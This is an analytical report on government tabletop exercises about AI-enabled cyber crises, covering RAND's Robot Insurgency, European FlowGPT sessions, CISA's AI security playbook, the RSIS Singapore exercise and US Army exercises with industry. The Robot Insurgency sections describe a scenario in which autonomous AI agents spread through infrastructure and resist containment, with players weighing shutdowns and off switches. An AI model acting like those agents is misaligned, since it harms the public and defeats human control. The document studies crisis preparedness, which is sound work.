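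The no-regret options were to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and make plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Even these options can cause harm, since isolating a data centre cuts off its customers, some of which may be hospitals or banks. Players knew that their emergency measures would have large economic and social effects, and they asked for estimates that nobody could give them. Better defences also take time to build, so they are more useful if a government starts work on them before the crisis.

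Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This makes a no-regret approach harder to keep to. Ministers who do not know who was responsible have a reason not to retaliate, but if they also expect another attack tomorrow, they will feel pressure to act against the most likely suspect.

In all four runs, players doubted that the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown, the obvious preventive measure. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the United States could coordinate a shutdown. Private companies own most of the machines, and some of the robots might have come from abroad, so officials would also need help from foreign manufacturers. In two runs that included a discussion of earlier prevention, players considered requiring off switches in such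 products, but raised concerns about security, civil rights and having to work with so many companies. Some suggested physical switches, because a software command might not work on a compromised machine.

The clearest disagreement reported was over what the government should ask civilians to do once it became known that AI agents had spread through much of the world's infrastructure. Players discussed this in two of the four runs. Some wanted a form of civil defence in which people might destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Neither run ended in agreement, but players in both thought the government would need effective messages whatever it decided.

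In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area and would presumably damage some of the systems the government was trying to save. Some players wanted to understand the agents' goals better so that they could communicate with them. They also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

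All four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but players in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed for it. This was one of the most serious practical problems raised, so the number of runs in which a point appears is a poor guide to its importance. A flaw that only one group notices may be the most useful thing a government learns from the series, because real officials could miss it too.

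### FlowGPT and the threshold of a national crisis

Shamir and colleagues describe three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. The organisers based the material on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of evidence about AI risks. In the scenario, criminals are exploiting a frontier model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyber attacks. The state has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears, with equivalent capabilities and few safety restrictions.

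Shamir and colleagues report the issues and priorities common to the three sessions, without separating the discussions by country. This helps to identify shared concerns, but readers cannot tell whether, for example, French officials were more reluctant than Dutch officials to act against a national AI company. They also count six main issues in their summary but list seven.

One of the officials' concerns was when the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Robot Insurgency largely settles this question in its opening briefing, which reports 26 deaths and a threat of war. FlowGPT leaves it open, and without clear triggers the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Afterwards, they wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds in advance.

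Large-scale crime makes it hard to decide which incidents need senior officials. If criminals used the model to attack 300 small companies in a week, the police and an insurer could deal with any one case, and none would normally reach a cabinet. Together, the attacks might overwhelm the country's incident response firms, but possibly no single office is responsible for tracking the total.

A threshold could measure damage, such as the number of hospitals unable to admit patients. Ministers could easily defend this threshold, but it would be reached late. A threshold based on how fast attacks are spreading would give more warning but also more false alarms. The use of AI would be a less useful threshold, because investigators may need days to establish it and a hospital without patient records needs the same help whether or not the attackers used AI. Evidence of AI use matters more for deciding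 what to do next, such as whether to contact a developer.

Fixed triggers also have drawbacks. Attackers who know the threshold can try to stay below it, and a threshold chosen for one year's AI may not suit the next year's. A government can avoid some of these problems by attaching the threshold to a modest first step. For example, a certain number of attacks in a day might automatically bring senior officials together, while ministers still decide whether to use emergency powers. A false alarm would then take up only a few hours of the officials' time.

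### Relying on the developer's word

Once the officials had agreed that the attacks were serious, they needed to know how much FlowGPT was contributing. They had no reliable way to find out, so they depended on the developer's own risk assessment, which was voluntary and might be biased. According to Shamir and colleagues, players therefore could not judge the level of risk with confidence. They wanted governments to have an independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks.

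The state's investment made the problem worse. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic damage of harming a strategic asset. The company therefore had a reason to play down the danger, and ministers had a reason to believe the company. An independent evaluator would help counter the company's bias. To counter the ministers' bias, it would probably also need some distance from the ministry that had funded the model, because officials who had championed the investment would not judge the results neutrally.

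Public money can also give a government some power over a developer. The European players saw funding and procurement rules as ways to get more information from companies. For example, a ministry could make a grant conditional on the developer sharing its safety tests and reporting serious misuse within a day. It would have to set those terms before paying, since a company that already has the money has less reason to accept them.

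The open-weight model in the second turn takes away this leverage. The government can still cut FlowGPT's funding or restrict access to it, but criminals can switch to the competitor's model. Independent evaluation still keeps much of its value because government specialists can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. They may learn more about its abilities, even as the government loses control over who uses it.

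This finding applies more to some countries than others. AISI, which helped to run the exercises, already does the kind of testing that the players wanted, so British ministers would start from a better position than the fictional cabinet. AISI also has an interest in governments valuing such work, but players in the American exercises, which it did not organise, made a similar request. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to capture and study versions of the hostile AI quickly. They were unsure whether the government should build this capability itself or obtain it through partnerships, since private companies employ most of the relevant experts. They also expected to rely on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about how the AI was behaving.

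### Cyber Surprise and the wider RAND series

All six runs of Cyber Surprise start from a scenario in which China has suddenly gained a lead in AI for cyber operations. Like the rest of the series, the exercise uses a two-hour version of the Day After format. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, had listed a report on the exercise as forthcoming in a post about the team's first year.

In Robot Insurgency, players know the damage and have to find the culprit. If a government instead learns of a Chinese lead, it already knows which country is involved, but it has to establish whether the lead is real, how long it will last and what China intends to do with it. It also has to decide how much to do before an attack. Waiting gives China time to use its advantage, while a forceful response could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Experience from Robot Insurgency offers little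 guidance on that choice because the harm in that exercise has already happened.

Another scenario in the series, Two Moonshots, also depends on checking a claim about AI progress. Predd, Chessen and Smith published its results in October 2025 in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the scenario, China announces a 200-billion-dollar effort to build, within twelve months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task as well as a person. An American company then says it has already succeeded and asks Washington for immediate support. Girven reports that players across six runs repeatedly raised the need for credible technical verification, rapid analysis of AI threats and a workable way to deal with the leading developers. Two Moonshots is not a cyber exercise and cannot substitute for Cyber Surprise, but its results suggest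 that the demand for independent evaluation extends beyond cases of model misuse.

RAND has run many such sessions. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour run. Ten of the runs reported since then concern an AI-designed virus and had 119 participants, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026). RAND's programme page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, now gives the total as hundreds of simulations. These totals cover many different crises, and a government seeking evidence about the Robot Insurgency scenario has only four runs to draw on.

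### Principals, staff and analysts

Smith and colleagues give an unusually clear account of who took part in Robot Insurgency. The totals in the table below are sums of their figures.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
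| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts filled two-thirds of the places, so describing the results simply as the views of senior officials would be misleading. Smith and colleagues write that two groups included principals in roles they knew first-hand and that the other two mixed former principals with analysts, but the report's table lists no principals in the third run.

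The differences between the groups are still useful. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, while 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts. Anything that Smith and colleagues report in all four runs therefore occurred in both groups, so it is less likely to reflect the habits of one profession. This applies to attribution, doubts about a shutdown and the wish for a channel to Beijing. The report does not identify the runs for points that arose in only one or two, such as the compromised telephone networks, so readers cannot tell whether officials or analysts noticed them.

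Principals are the best source on how people with authority weigh a military response against its political risks, because they have made such choices or been present when others made them. The seven former principals in Robot Insurgency included deputy secretaries from several administrations. Their experience may be out of date, particularly on AI, and such a small group cannot represent everyone who might hold these posts in a real crisis. The report on the exercise also combines their remarks with those of the other participants, so it offers no separate evidence on how principals decide.

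Staff are better placed to say whether a plan exists and who would carry it out. Players in Robot Insurgency said that the United States had not worked out how to find, track and shut down compromised systems. This is fairly strong evidence of a gap if it came from an official who writes such plans, but an informed guess if it came from a junior analyst. Even an official's silence is hard to interpret, because the official might know of a secret plan but not be free to mention it.

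Analysts can contribute technical knowledge that ministers lack, and they suit early trial runs like those RAND held in 1995. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options as it gained experience. If the runs are numbered in the order they took place, the group consisting only of officials played the most refined version. Any difference between that group and the earlier ones could then come from the players or the revisions.

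Who was not invited also matters. Smith and colleagues list current officials from War, State, Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence community among those they invited. The list does not include Homeland Security, the parent department of CISA. Yet players did not know which infrastructure most needed protection, and fell back on the critical sectors that Homeland Security had defined. Part of this uncertainty may therefore have come from the choice of invitees. A sponsor could check this easily by putting the same question to someone from CISA.

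RAND also looked for people who worked on AI policy or had expressed an interest in it, then added others they recommended. Such players are likely to arrive believing that advanced AI could cause a serious crisis, so their agreement about the size of the threat is weak evidence of how large it is. Their disagreements about what to do are more informative. The team deliberately mixed AI specialists with policymakers who had little technical background, which probably made the discussion more like one in a real cabinet.

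The European groups were more uniform because every player was a senior official. They mostly played people senior to them, since civil servants do not sit in cabinet. An official who has never faced an election may misjudge how a minister would feel about admitting that a publicly funded model had helped criminals. The players treated that admission as a major obstacle, so the sessions are good evidence that officials expect the problem but weaker evidence of how ministers would resolve it.

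### Which results recur

Robot Insurgency and the FlowGPT exercises differ in country, attacker and type of player, so a result that appears in both is less likely to depend on any one of these.

| Issue | Robot Insurgency | FlowGPT exercises | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the AI system | Players wanted rapid analysis, perhaps with help from AI companies | Officials depended on the developer's own assessment | Recurs in both |
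| Knowing what to protect | Players had no detailed list of vulnerable infrastructure | National agencies had no baseline review of their exposure | Recurs in both |
| Working with other countries | Players wanted plans and a channel to China before a crisis | Negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun | Recurs, with different partners |
| Informing the public | Two of four groups discussed it and disagreed about civilians' role | Officials preferred specific advice for those most exposed | Recurs in part |
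| Identifying the attacker | Central to every response in the first turn | Not among the main issues | FlowGPT's attackers are criminals from the start |
| Declaring a national crisis | Not among the main issues | Took up time in discussion | Robot Insurgency opens with deaths and a threat of war |
| Acting against a national AI company | Not among the main issues | A major political obstacle | FlowGPT's developer has state backing |

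The need to know what to protect is probably the most practical of the recurring results. In both sets, players tried to set priorities during the emergency with information that somebody should have gathered earlier. A government can review exposed systems without settling any argument about runaway AI, and the review would also help against ordinary criminals.

Players in both sets thought governments would struggle to organise international cooperation during the crisis, but they had different partners in mind. The Americans were mainly concerned with China. The Europeans debated whether to share threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted allies or widely, even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing might help more potential victims defend themselves, but it could also show an adversary what the government knows and how it found out. A recommendation simply to "improve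 cooperation" would leave this choice unstated.

The two sets are also less independent than they look, because both used RAND's Day After method, with two turns and a crisis that worsens in the second. In Robot Insurgency, notetakers listened specifically for capabilities and plans that players wanted. Groups questioned this way will nearly always list things the government lacks, and players do not have to pay for any of them. When the same request appears in several runs, it shows that players agree about a gap, but not that filling the gap would have changed the outcome or been the best use of the money.

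Some repeated results may come from the briefing. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems, so it is unsurprising that every group discussed one. The groups' doubts about whether a shutdown could work are more interesting, because the scenario did not require them. Readers of an after-action report can check other findings the same way, by asking whether the organisers introduced the idea before any player suggested it.

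RAND has begun to compare results across scenarios more systematically. In November 2026 Shenk, Girven and colleagues published *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which pools results from 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026, using two scenarios about economic disruption by AGI. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets could cope. A similar report on the cyber scenarios could show how often each concern arose and in what kind of group.

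### Playing again with the missing capabilities

In the Robot Insurgency report, Smith and colleagues say they plan to run the scenario again with more carefully developed options, which could come closer to testing what the players asked for. In one version, players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly. Another might assume earlier investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They want to find out which capabilities would help most and should therefore be prioritised.

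Rapid attribution would be a good capability to test first, since players in 2025 thought so much depended on it. RAND could let new groups learn within an hour that an AI system acted alone. It would need to keep the rest of the scenario the same, including the response options. If the new groups contact Beijing and lock down networks much sooner than earlier groups did, faster attribution looks valuable. But they may still be unable to shut anything down, in which case the government might do better to fund that ability first.

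The result would also depend on how good the new capability is. A tool that always names the right culprit may never exist, and players who rely on one could learn to expect a certainty that real intelligence services cannot provide. Giving them an answer that is late or uncertain would be more realistic, and would show whether it still changes their decision.

RAND also suggests giving players a finished response plan and asking them to criticise it. This may suit senior officials better than asking what capabilities they wish they had. Someone who has run a department can often see within minutes that a plan needs a signature from a person who can't be reached at night, or a power that a court would take a week to grant. Such objections are specific enough for staff to follow up the next day. Organisers could make the exercise more demanding by giving players several plans and a limited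 budget, so that they have to decide which capabilities they want most.

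## Exercises with government and companies at the same table

Experienced officials can often spot a missing signature in a government plan, but responding to an AI-enabled attack also depends on company staff. If ministers want to disconnect a hospital network, the company that runs it knows how long that will take and what will stop working. Its staff are also often the first to notice an intruder. Only the developer of a closed AI model can suspend attackers' accounts, but the officials in the FlowGPT exercises had nobody from such a company to question.

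A developer can also see patterns across many attacks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts the company had tied to malicious use, and matched the users' methods to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. No government could have done this without Anthropic's records. Governments may also need a developer's cooperation to use its newest models for defence. According to people cited in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CISA got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in June 2026. At the time, the White House had not set clear rules for how the agency should use it.

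A company in the room can correct officials' guesses about all this. It may also want to sell them something, or to avoid blame.

### CISA's two exercises and the playbook

In June 2024 more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans with companies, led the session. According to CISA, the participants included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, as well as the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice. Several firms that sell protection for AI systems, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, also took part.

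The scenario was about an attack on an AI system, so the exercise is weak evidence of how the same people would handle an AI-enabled attack on, say, a power company. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident at the time, but later posted the scenario and objectives on its page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The organisers wanted to find out what information government and companies could share, how companies would respond as an incident moved through several stages, where both sides' response plans were weak, and what each side needed from the other. These are questions about information and procedure, which explains why CISA invited specialists. An exercise on who may order a company to switch off its model would have needed more senior people.

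The most concrete result that CISA made public was a better idea of whom to call. Clayton Romans, an associate director of the JCDC, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency find the right contacts in companies and helped companies find theirs in government. This matters because defenders can lose hours looking for the right person.

The second exercise took place in September 2024 at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and services to AI developers, and used a scenario from the financial sector. CISA tested a draft of its playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their own systems. It made sense to explore the problem in the first session, mostly with companies that make or protect AI systems, and then test a plan with organisations that would have to use it.

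CISA published the playbook on 14 January 2025. It explains how companies can report and share details of flaws in AI systems and of attacks in progress, as Axios reported in *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook covers businesses that use AI as well as developers. The exercises clearly fed into the playbook, but CISA's page for the series includes only the first scenario, without the second one or an after-action report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which parts of the draft failed in September, or which changes companies asked for and did not get.

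Lucas, who took part in the exercise, praises CISA's handling of it in *Thoughts* but considers "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. The companies in such a group are also one another's customers, competitors and suppliers. A cloud company that finds a flaw in a model it hosts might gladly tell the developer but not the developer's rivals. Lucas suspects that companies may already have enough channels and stay silent because the risks of sharing seem larger than the benefits. If so, a playbook that mainly describes a channel will change little. He suggests starting from what each organisation lacks, since that would show what might persuade it to take part.

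Lucas also asked whether an AI security incident differs from any other, and his first impression was that existing procedures could be adapted. Other participants told Axios that the response would need a different playbook. Companies that sell AI security have a commercial reason to prefer the second view, though it may still be right. Organisers could look for evidence by giving players an ordinary incident plan and recording where it falls short.

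### What has happened since January 2025

A new administration took office six days after CISA published the playbook, and the arrangements behind it have since weakened. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (Federal News Network, *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*, 2025). The council had let officials and infrastructure companies confer without the open-meeting rules that usually apply to outside advisers. In July the JCDC went from more than 100 support contractors at one firm to 10 because the department did not renew a contract in time. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the unit had few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and manage relations with other agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to protect its work but would not specify them. By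 April 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its workforce in a year, according to a member of Congress quoted in PYMNTS's *Cyber Experts Say DHS Funding Cuts Have Stalled Security*.

The government has been setting up other bodies. In February 2026 a CISA official said that a centre where AI companies could exchange threat information was making progress but had no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The agency was also working on a replacement for the advisory council. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about flaws found by advanced AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Experts said that official promises about Gold Eagle, the government's programme for coordinating work on such flaws, were overblown, although the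 programme could help organisations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). By November the White House also had an AI task force, and CISA was missing from public discussions of it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

These changes reduce the value of what CISA learned in 2024, because companies' contacts then were with the JCDC. An American organiser can easily check the effect by asking each company separately, before the session, which office it would call first about an attack. Different answers would reveal a coordination problem before the exercise begins.

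The legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or with one another. Without that protection, a company might worry that an exchange with a competitor could look like collusion. The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is blocking any long renewal that doesn't include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

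The latest stopgap extension of legal protections for sharing cyber threat information runs to 11 December 2026. In November, 35 industry groups pressed Congress for a longer extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Banks, utilities and others want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

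The lapse seems to have had only a modest practical effect so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He thinks the law's definitions already cover much of what AI requires, but he would add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Daniel's view deserves weight because he did not describe a collapse in sharing, even though his association would benefit from a stronger law. Exercise designers could use the lapse as a realistic inject. Halfway through a session, a company's lawyer could learn that the protection expired at midnight, and players would find out how much of their plan had depended on it.

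### The Berkeley, RSIS and Fortinet series

A series led by Gil Baram of the University of California, Berkeley, deals with crime committed using AI, rather than the attacks on AI covered in CISA's exercises. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity runs the series with Fortinet, a company that sells security products. According to a Fortinet text on IT-Online, the organizers planned to combine tabletop exercises with surveys, workshops and interviews. This mix is sensible because an interviewer can later ask participants why they said nothing during the game.

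The first exercise brought together people from industry, law enforcement, local government and universities at Berkeley in December 2024. *AI, Cybercrime, and Society* (Channapattan, Baram and colleagues, 2025), a two-page conference paper that draws on the exercise, stresses collaboration between sectors and the usefulness of AI to both criminals and defenders. Participants could probably have reached those conclusions without an exercise. The third, which Fortinet described in *From Theory to Pressure* (2026), combined AI impersonation, a break-in through another company and pressure from a ransomware gang.

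The Singapore exercise of October 2025 produced more specific findings. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) organised it, and Baram led it with Derek Manky of Fortinet. The players came from government agencies, critical infrastructure operators, other companies and universities. The scenario began with a breach at one company and grew into disruption across essential services. *Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime* (Huang, 2026) reports what the players did.

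Players wanted to settle who was responsible for what and who could make decisions before they discussed tools or forensic work. Each had arrived with unspoken assumptions about when to report an incident and whom to tell. Huang concludes that unclear authority can delay a response as badly as a technical gap. The setting may partly explain this focus on roles, because people from a dozen organisations who have just met will naturally start by asking who does what. But a real attack would bring together many of the same strangers and give them less time to work out their roles.

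The Singapore players were far more restrained about attribution than the Americans in Robot Insurgency, who made nearly everything depend on it. In Singapore, players treated naming the attacker as a policy choice with legal and diplomatic consequences, and put containment and public confidence first. They also worried about false flags, in which attackers copy another group's methods to mislead investigators. Huang recommends that governments separate the technical investigation from the decision to name someone, and set out in advance when naming is necessary and when it is optional.

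The American game opened with a lethal attack and a threat of war, while the Singapore scenario started as a crime against a company. Companies also have little use for a public accusation, which may explain some of the restraint in a mixed group. A government could test this by giving the same evidence to a group of officials and a mixed group.

Players were also slow to escalate. They did not think early signs of compromise justified bringing in outsiders, and waited until evidence had accumulated or the harm had spread beyond one organisation or sector. They recognised that AI could make waiting more harmful, because an attack can grow while they are still confirming it. Huang proposes escalating in smaller steps. A company might share information early, then coordinate with others in its sector, then involve the government, without any of this automatically leading to a public announcement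 or emergency powers. This resembles attaching a crisis threshold to a modest first action, but it applies earlier, when only the companies know that anything has happened.

Huang does not say how many people took part or disagreed, so the account is one observer's impression of one session. It shows little sign of a sales pitch, although a Fortinet executive helped lead the discussion. Huang recommends clearer use of existing policies and says governments do not need an entirely new structure. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybercrime, and the Reassessment of Security*, Trajano, Ang and Cayabyab (2026) also conclude from the exercise that officials must often decide before anyone knows an attack's purpose or extent.

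### The US Army's exercises

The US Army has invited companies for a different reason, which is to find technology it can use soon. Its first AI tabletop, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives whose companies were together worth more than $15 trillion. The exercise launched Project ARIA, a programme to supply AI to units in the field, automate budgeting and manage supply chains. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes this exercise and its successor on 27 April 2026. The April event brought 14 senior security executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks to the Pentagon for half a day. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, helped design and moderate it.

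The scenario was set in a Pacific crisis in which an adversary's AI outpaces human defenders. Each executive made suggestions, and officers and officials then asked questions, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The exercise did not simulate the crisis step by step. With 14 executives and half a day, each would have had perhaps a quarter of an hour. The format collects ideas efficiently from busy people, but nobody tested the suggestions against an attacker who might fool the new defences.

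The Army also decided in advance that AI was the right response. It wanted to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, and asked the executives to identify existing AI tools. If the attack is too fast for humans and the players may propose only AI, they will recommend AI. The exercise could help the Army choose among uses of AI, but it could not show whether the same money would do more good if spent on replacing old systems, even though the executives also discussed the weaknesses such systems cause.

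Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said he wrote down 19 things, none of them a product. The most important was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. His staff began work on a scale that would give agents more freedom as the threat grows. For example, an agent might have to ask a person before cutting off part of a network in peacetime, but not in wartime.

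This policy question is worth a commander's time, and the list suggests that the executives did more than advertise. But a conclusion can favour a whole industry even if it doesn't promote a particular product. If the Army lets agents act with less supervision, it will probably buy more of them, and most of the companies in the room could benefit.

The Army also planned to buy some of the tools suggested at the exercise, with money it had already set aside, and to try them in two cyber defence units. It hoped to begin these pilots within 30 to 90 days. Pilots can show whether a tool works, which a discussion cannot. They would be more convincing if the Army also tried products from companies it had not invited, and recorded how often each agent blocked legitimate users.

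### Conflicts of interest

A company that sells cyber defences benefits if officials leave an exercise more frightened, while a developer whose model helped the attackers benefits if they leave reassured. Some companies are in both positions. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a worldwide surge in AI-powered cyber defence and warned that defenders had only a narrow window (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). Some signatories build the models that worry defenders, and some would sell the defences the appeal calls for. The warning may well be right, since AISI, which has no product to sell, has also found that attackers' potential tools are improving quickly, but its tests do not show that these companies' products are the best response.

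Mixed exercises sometimes reach conclusions that large suppliers might not welcome. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law held one on a state attacking critical infrastructure, and recommended action on the risk that too many organisations depend on the same few technology companies. A conflict of interest is harder to detect when it keeps a proposal from being made. Neither Huang's recommendations nor the Army's public account covers who should pay when a company's product fails. Players may have had good reasons to leave this out, or they may have found it awkward to raise in front of the companies.

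Organisers can limit the problem by separating the roles of witness and adviser. A developer's safety lead can tell ministers how long it takes to suspend an account, then stay silent while they decide whether to request a suspension. Some organisers may prefer to have company staff represent a fictional firm, so that nobody has to defend an employer. Staff can then admit mistakes more easily, but their answers are less exact because a fictional firm has no real suspension procedure.

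Disclosing interests takes little effort and should be routine. Before the session, each participant can list what their employer sells, its contracts with the government and any investigation it faces, and the after-action report can include the list. The CISA press release on the June exercise quoted ten company representatives and noted that the agency endorsed no product. Readers would have learned more from a line on what each company sells. But disclosure only warns the other players, who still need someone who can contradict a doubtful claim.

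A rival firm can challenge a company's claims. If one developer says that it needs three days to trace an attacker's accounts, an engineer from another may point out that it takes six hours. But rivals share some interests, such as avoiding strict liability, and they may reveal less in front of each other. An independent expert from a university or a government testing body is more useful on subjects where the rivals share an interest, provided that no company in the room funds the expert's work.

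Ministers also need time without the companies. Suppose they are considering whether to ban a developer from public contracts. In a government-only turn, they could discuss whether they believe the developer and whether they can manage without it. The companies would then return, hear the decision and have a chance to point out mistakes. If the notetaker records what ministers wanted before the companies spoke, after they spoke and after they left, the record will also show how much the companies influenced ministers. A government that buys something as a result of the exercise should hold an open competition, so that the companies it invited don't have an advantage.

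### Which company roles to invite

Which company representatives to invite depends on the decision being discussed. The chief executives at the Army's first exercise could commit their companies to a project, but few chief executives know how their staff isolate a server. The security executives at the second exercise were better placed to discuss defence. An exercise on a crisis that affects the public needs a wider mix of representatives.

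| Role | What this person can tell officials | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Head of security at the attacked company | Which systems the intruders have reached and how quickly staff can isolate them | May play down earlier lapses |
| Company lawyer | What the company may share, what it must report and who could sue it | Often advises saying less |
| Head of communications | What customers already know and when the company will make a statement | Protects the company's reputation |
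| Model safety lead at an AI developer | What the attackers asked the model to do, and whom else a suspension would affect | Is judging the employer's own safeguards |
| Operator of a power, water or hospital system | How long the service can run by hand and what a disconnection would break | Bears the cost of any shutdown |

A company's lawyer and head of communications are worth including in the exercise because their decisions can affect the government's response, even though neither can stop an intruder. The head of security may be willing to send the government a list of compromised machines at nine o'clock, while the lawyer wants until the evening to read the customer contracts. The government would then have to wait until evening for a list it had hoped to finish acting on by then. The communications team might also blame a foreign state in a press release while ministers are still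 deciding whether to do so.

A two-hour session for about ten players has no room for all five roles from several companies. Organisers can give permanent seats to the people whose consent the decision requires and keep the others available by telephone, which also tests whether they answer.

### Confidentiality

Companies will not discuss their weaknesses if they expect their comments to become public. Many policy meetings therefore use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal the speaker or the speaker's organisation. The rule works poorly in a small group because if only one AI developer attends, a report that quotes "a developer" identifies the company. Inviting at least two companies of each kind makes it harder to identify speakers and easier to check their claims.

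People can also be cautious in front of rivals, customers and regulators, whatever the rule on publication. A company that admits to a real flaw may have to tell its customers, and a regulator cannot easily disregard what it has heard. Designers can reduce this risk by telling players to discuss only the fictional companies, and by arranging a private conversation afterwards about any real issues that come up.

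Withholding speakers' identities makes an exercise's findings harder for outsiders to judge. If a report says that "participants" wanted the government to buy more AI defences, readers need to know whether they were generals or vendors. The notetaker can record the kind of organisation behind each important point without naming the speaker. The report can then say, for example, that three infrastructure operators opposed an idea that both security vendors supported. Organisers should agree on this with the companies beforehand, because a lawyer who first sees these attributions after the exercise will probably delete them.

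They can also publish the scenario after the session, as CISA did with its first one. A properly invented scenario contains no company's secrets, and another government can run it with different companies to see whether they give the same advice.

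## Exercises among allied governments and financial authorities

Allied exercises let officials practise the decisions their governments would have to make together in a cross-border attack, when each government would depend on what the others were willing to say and do. Governments that run the same scenario separately can compare their decisions afterwards, but they do not practise making them jointly. Allied exercises are harder to organise than national ones because the countries have different laws, secrets and ideas of what counts as an attack.

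### What changes when several governments play

In one possible scenario, AI agents lock patient records in three allied countries on the same morning. Two patients die in the first country, and its government calls it an armed attack. The second hands the case to the police. The third has suffered no serious harm and wants to wait. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger its mutual defence clause, but its members decide case by case, without an agreed threshold. Organisers can bring out these differences by asking each delegation to write down what it would call the attack before anyone speaks. Otherwise, smaller countries may follow the largest one, which would hide the disagreement.

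Differences between national laws cause delays that ministers may not expect. One country's cyber agency might be able to order a company off the network, while a neighbouring country's agency would need a judge's approval. A third country's privacy law might stop officials from sending a list of infected computers abroad. It helps to give each delegation a one-page summary of only its own country's laws, so that players have to ask allies what they can do by tonight, as they would in a crisis.

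Allies also hold intelligence that they cannot show one another. NATO runs its annual Cyber Coalition exercise from a centre in Tallinn, the only cyber centre with NATO accreditation, which covers material up to NATO Secret, according to Fiorenza in *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025*. A tabletop for ministers doesn't need an accredited centre because its organisers can invent the intelligence. But if every player can read every report, the exercise leaves out the limits on sharing that would slow down a real response. It is better for organisers to mark each report with the countries that may see it and hold players to the markings. A minister might then know that an ally is about to accuse the wrong state but not be allowed to explain why the accusation is wrong.

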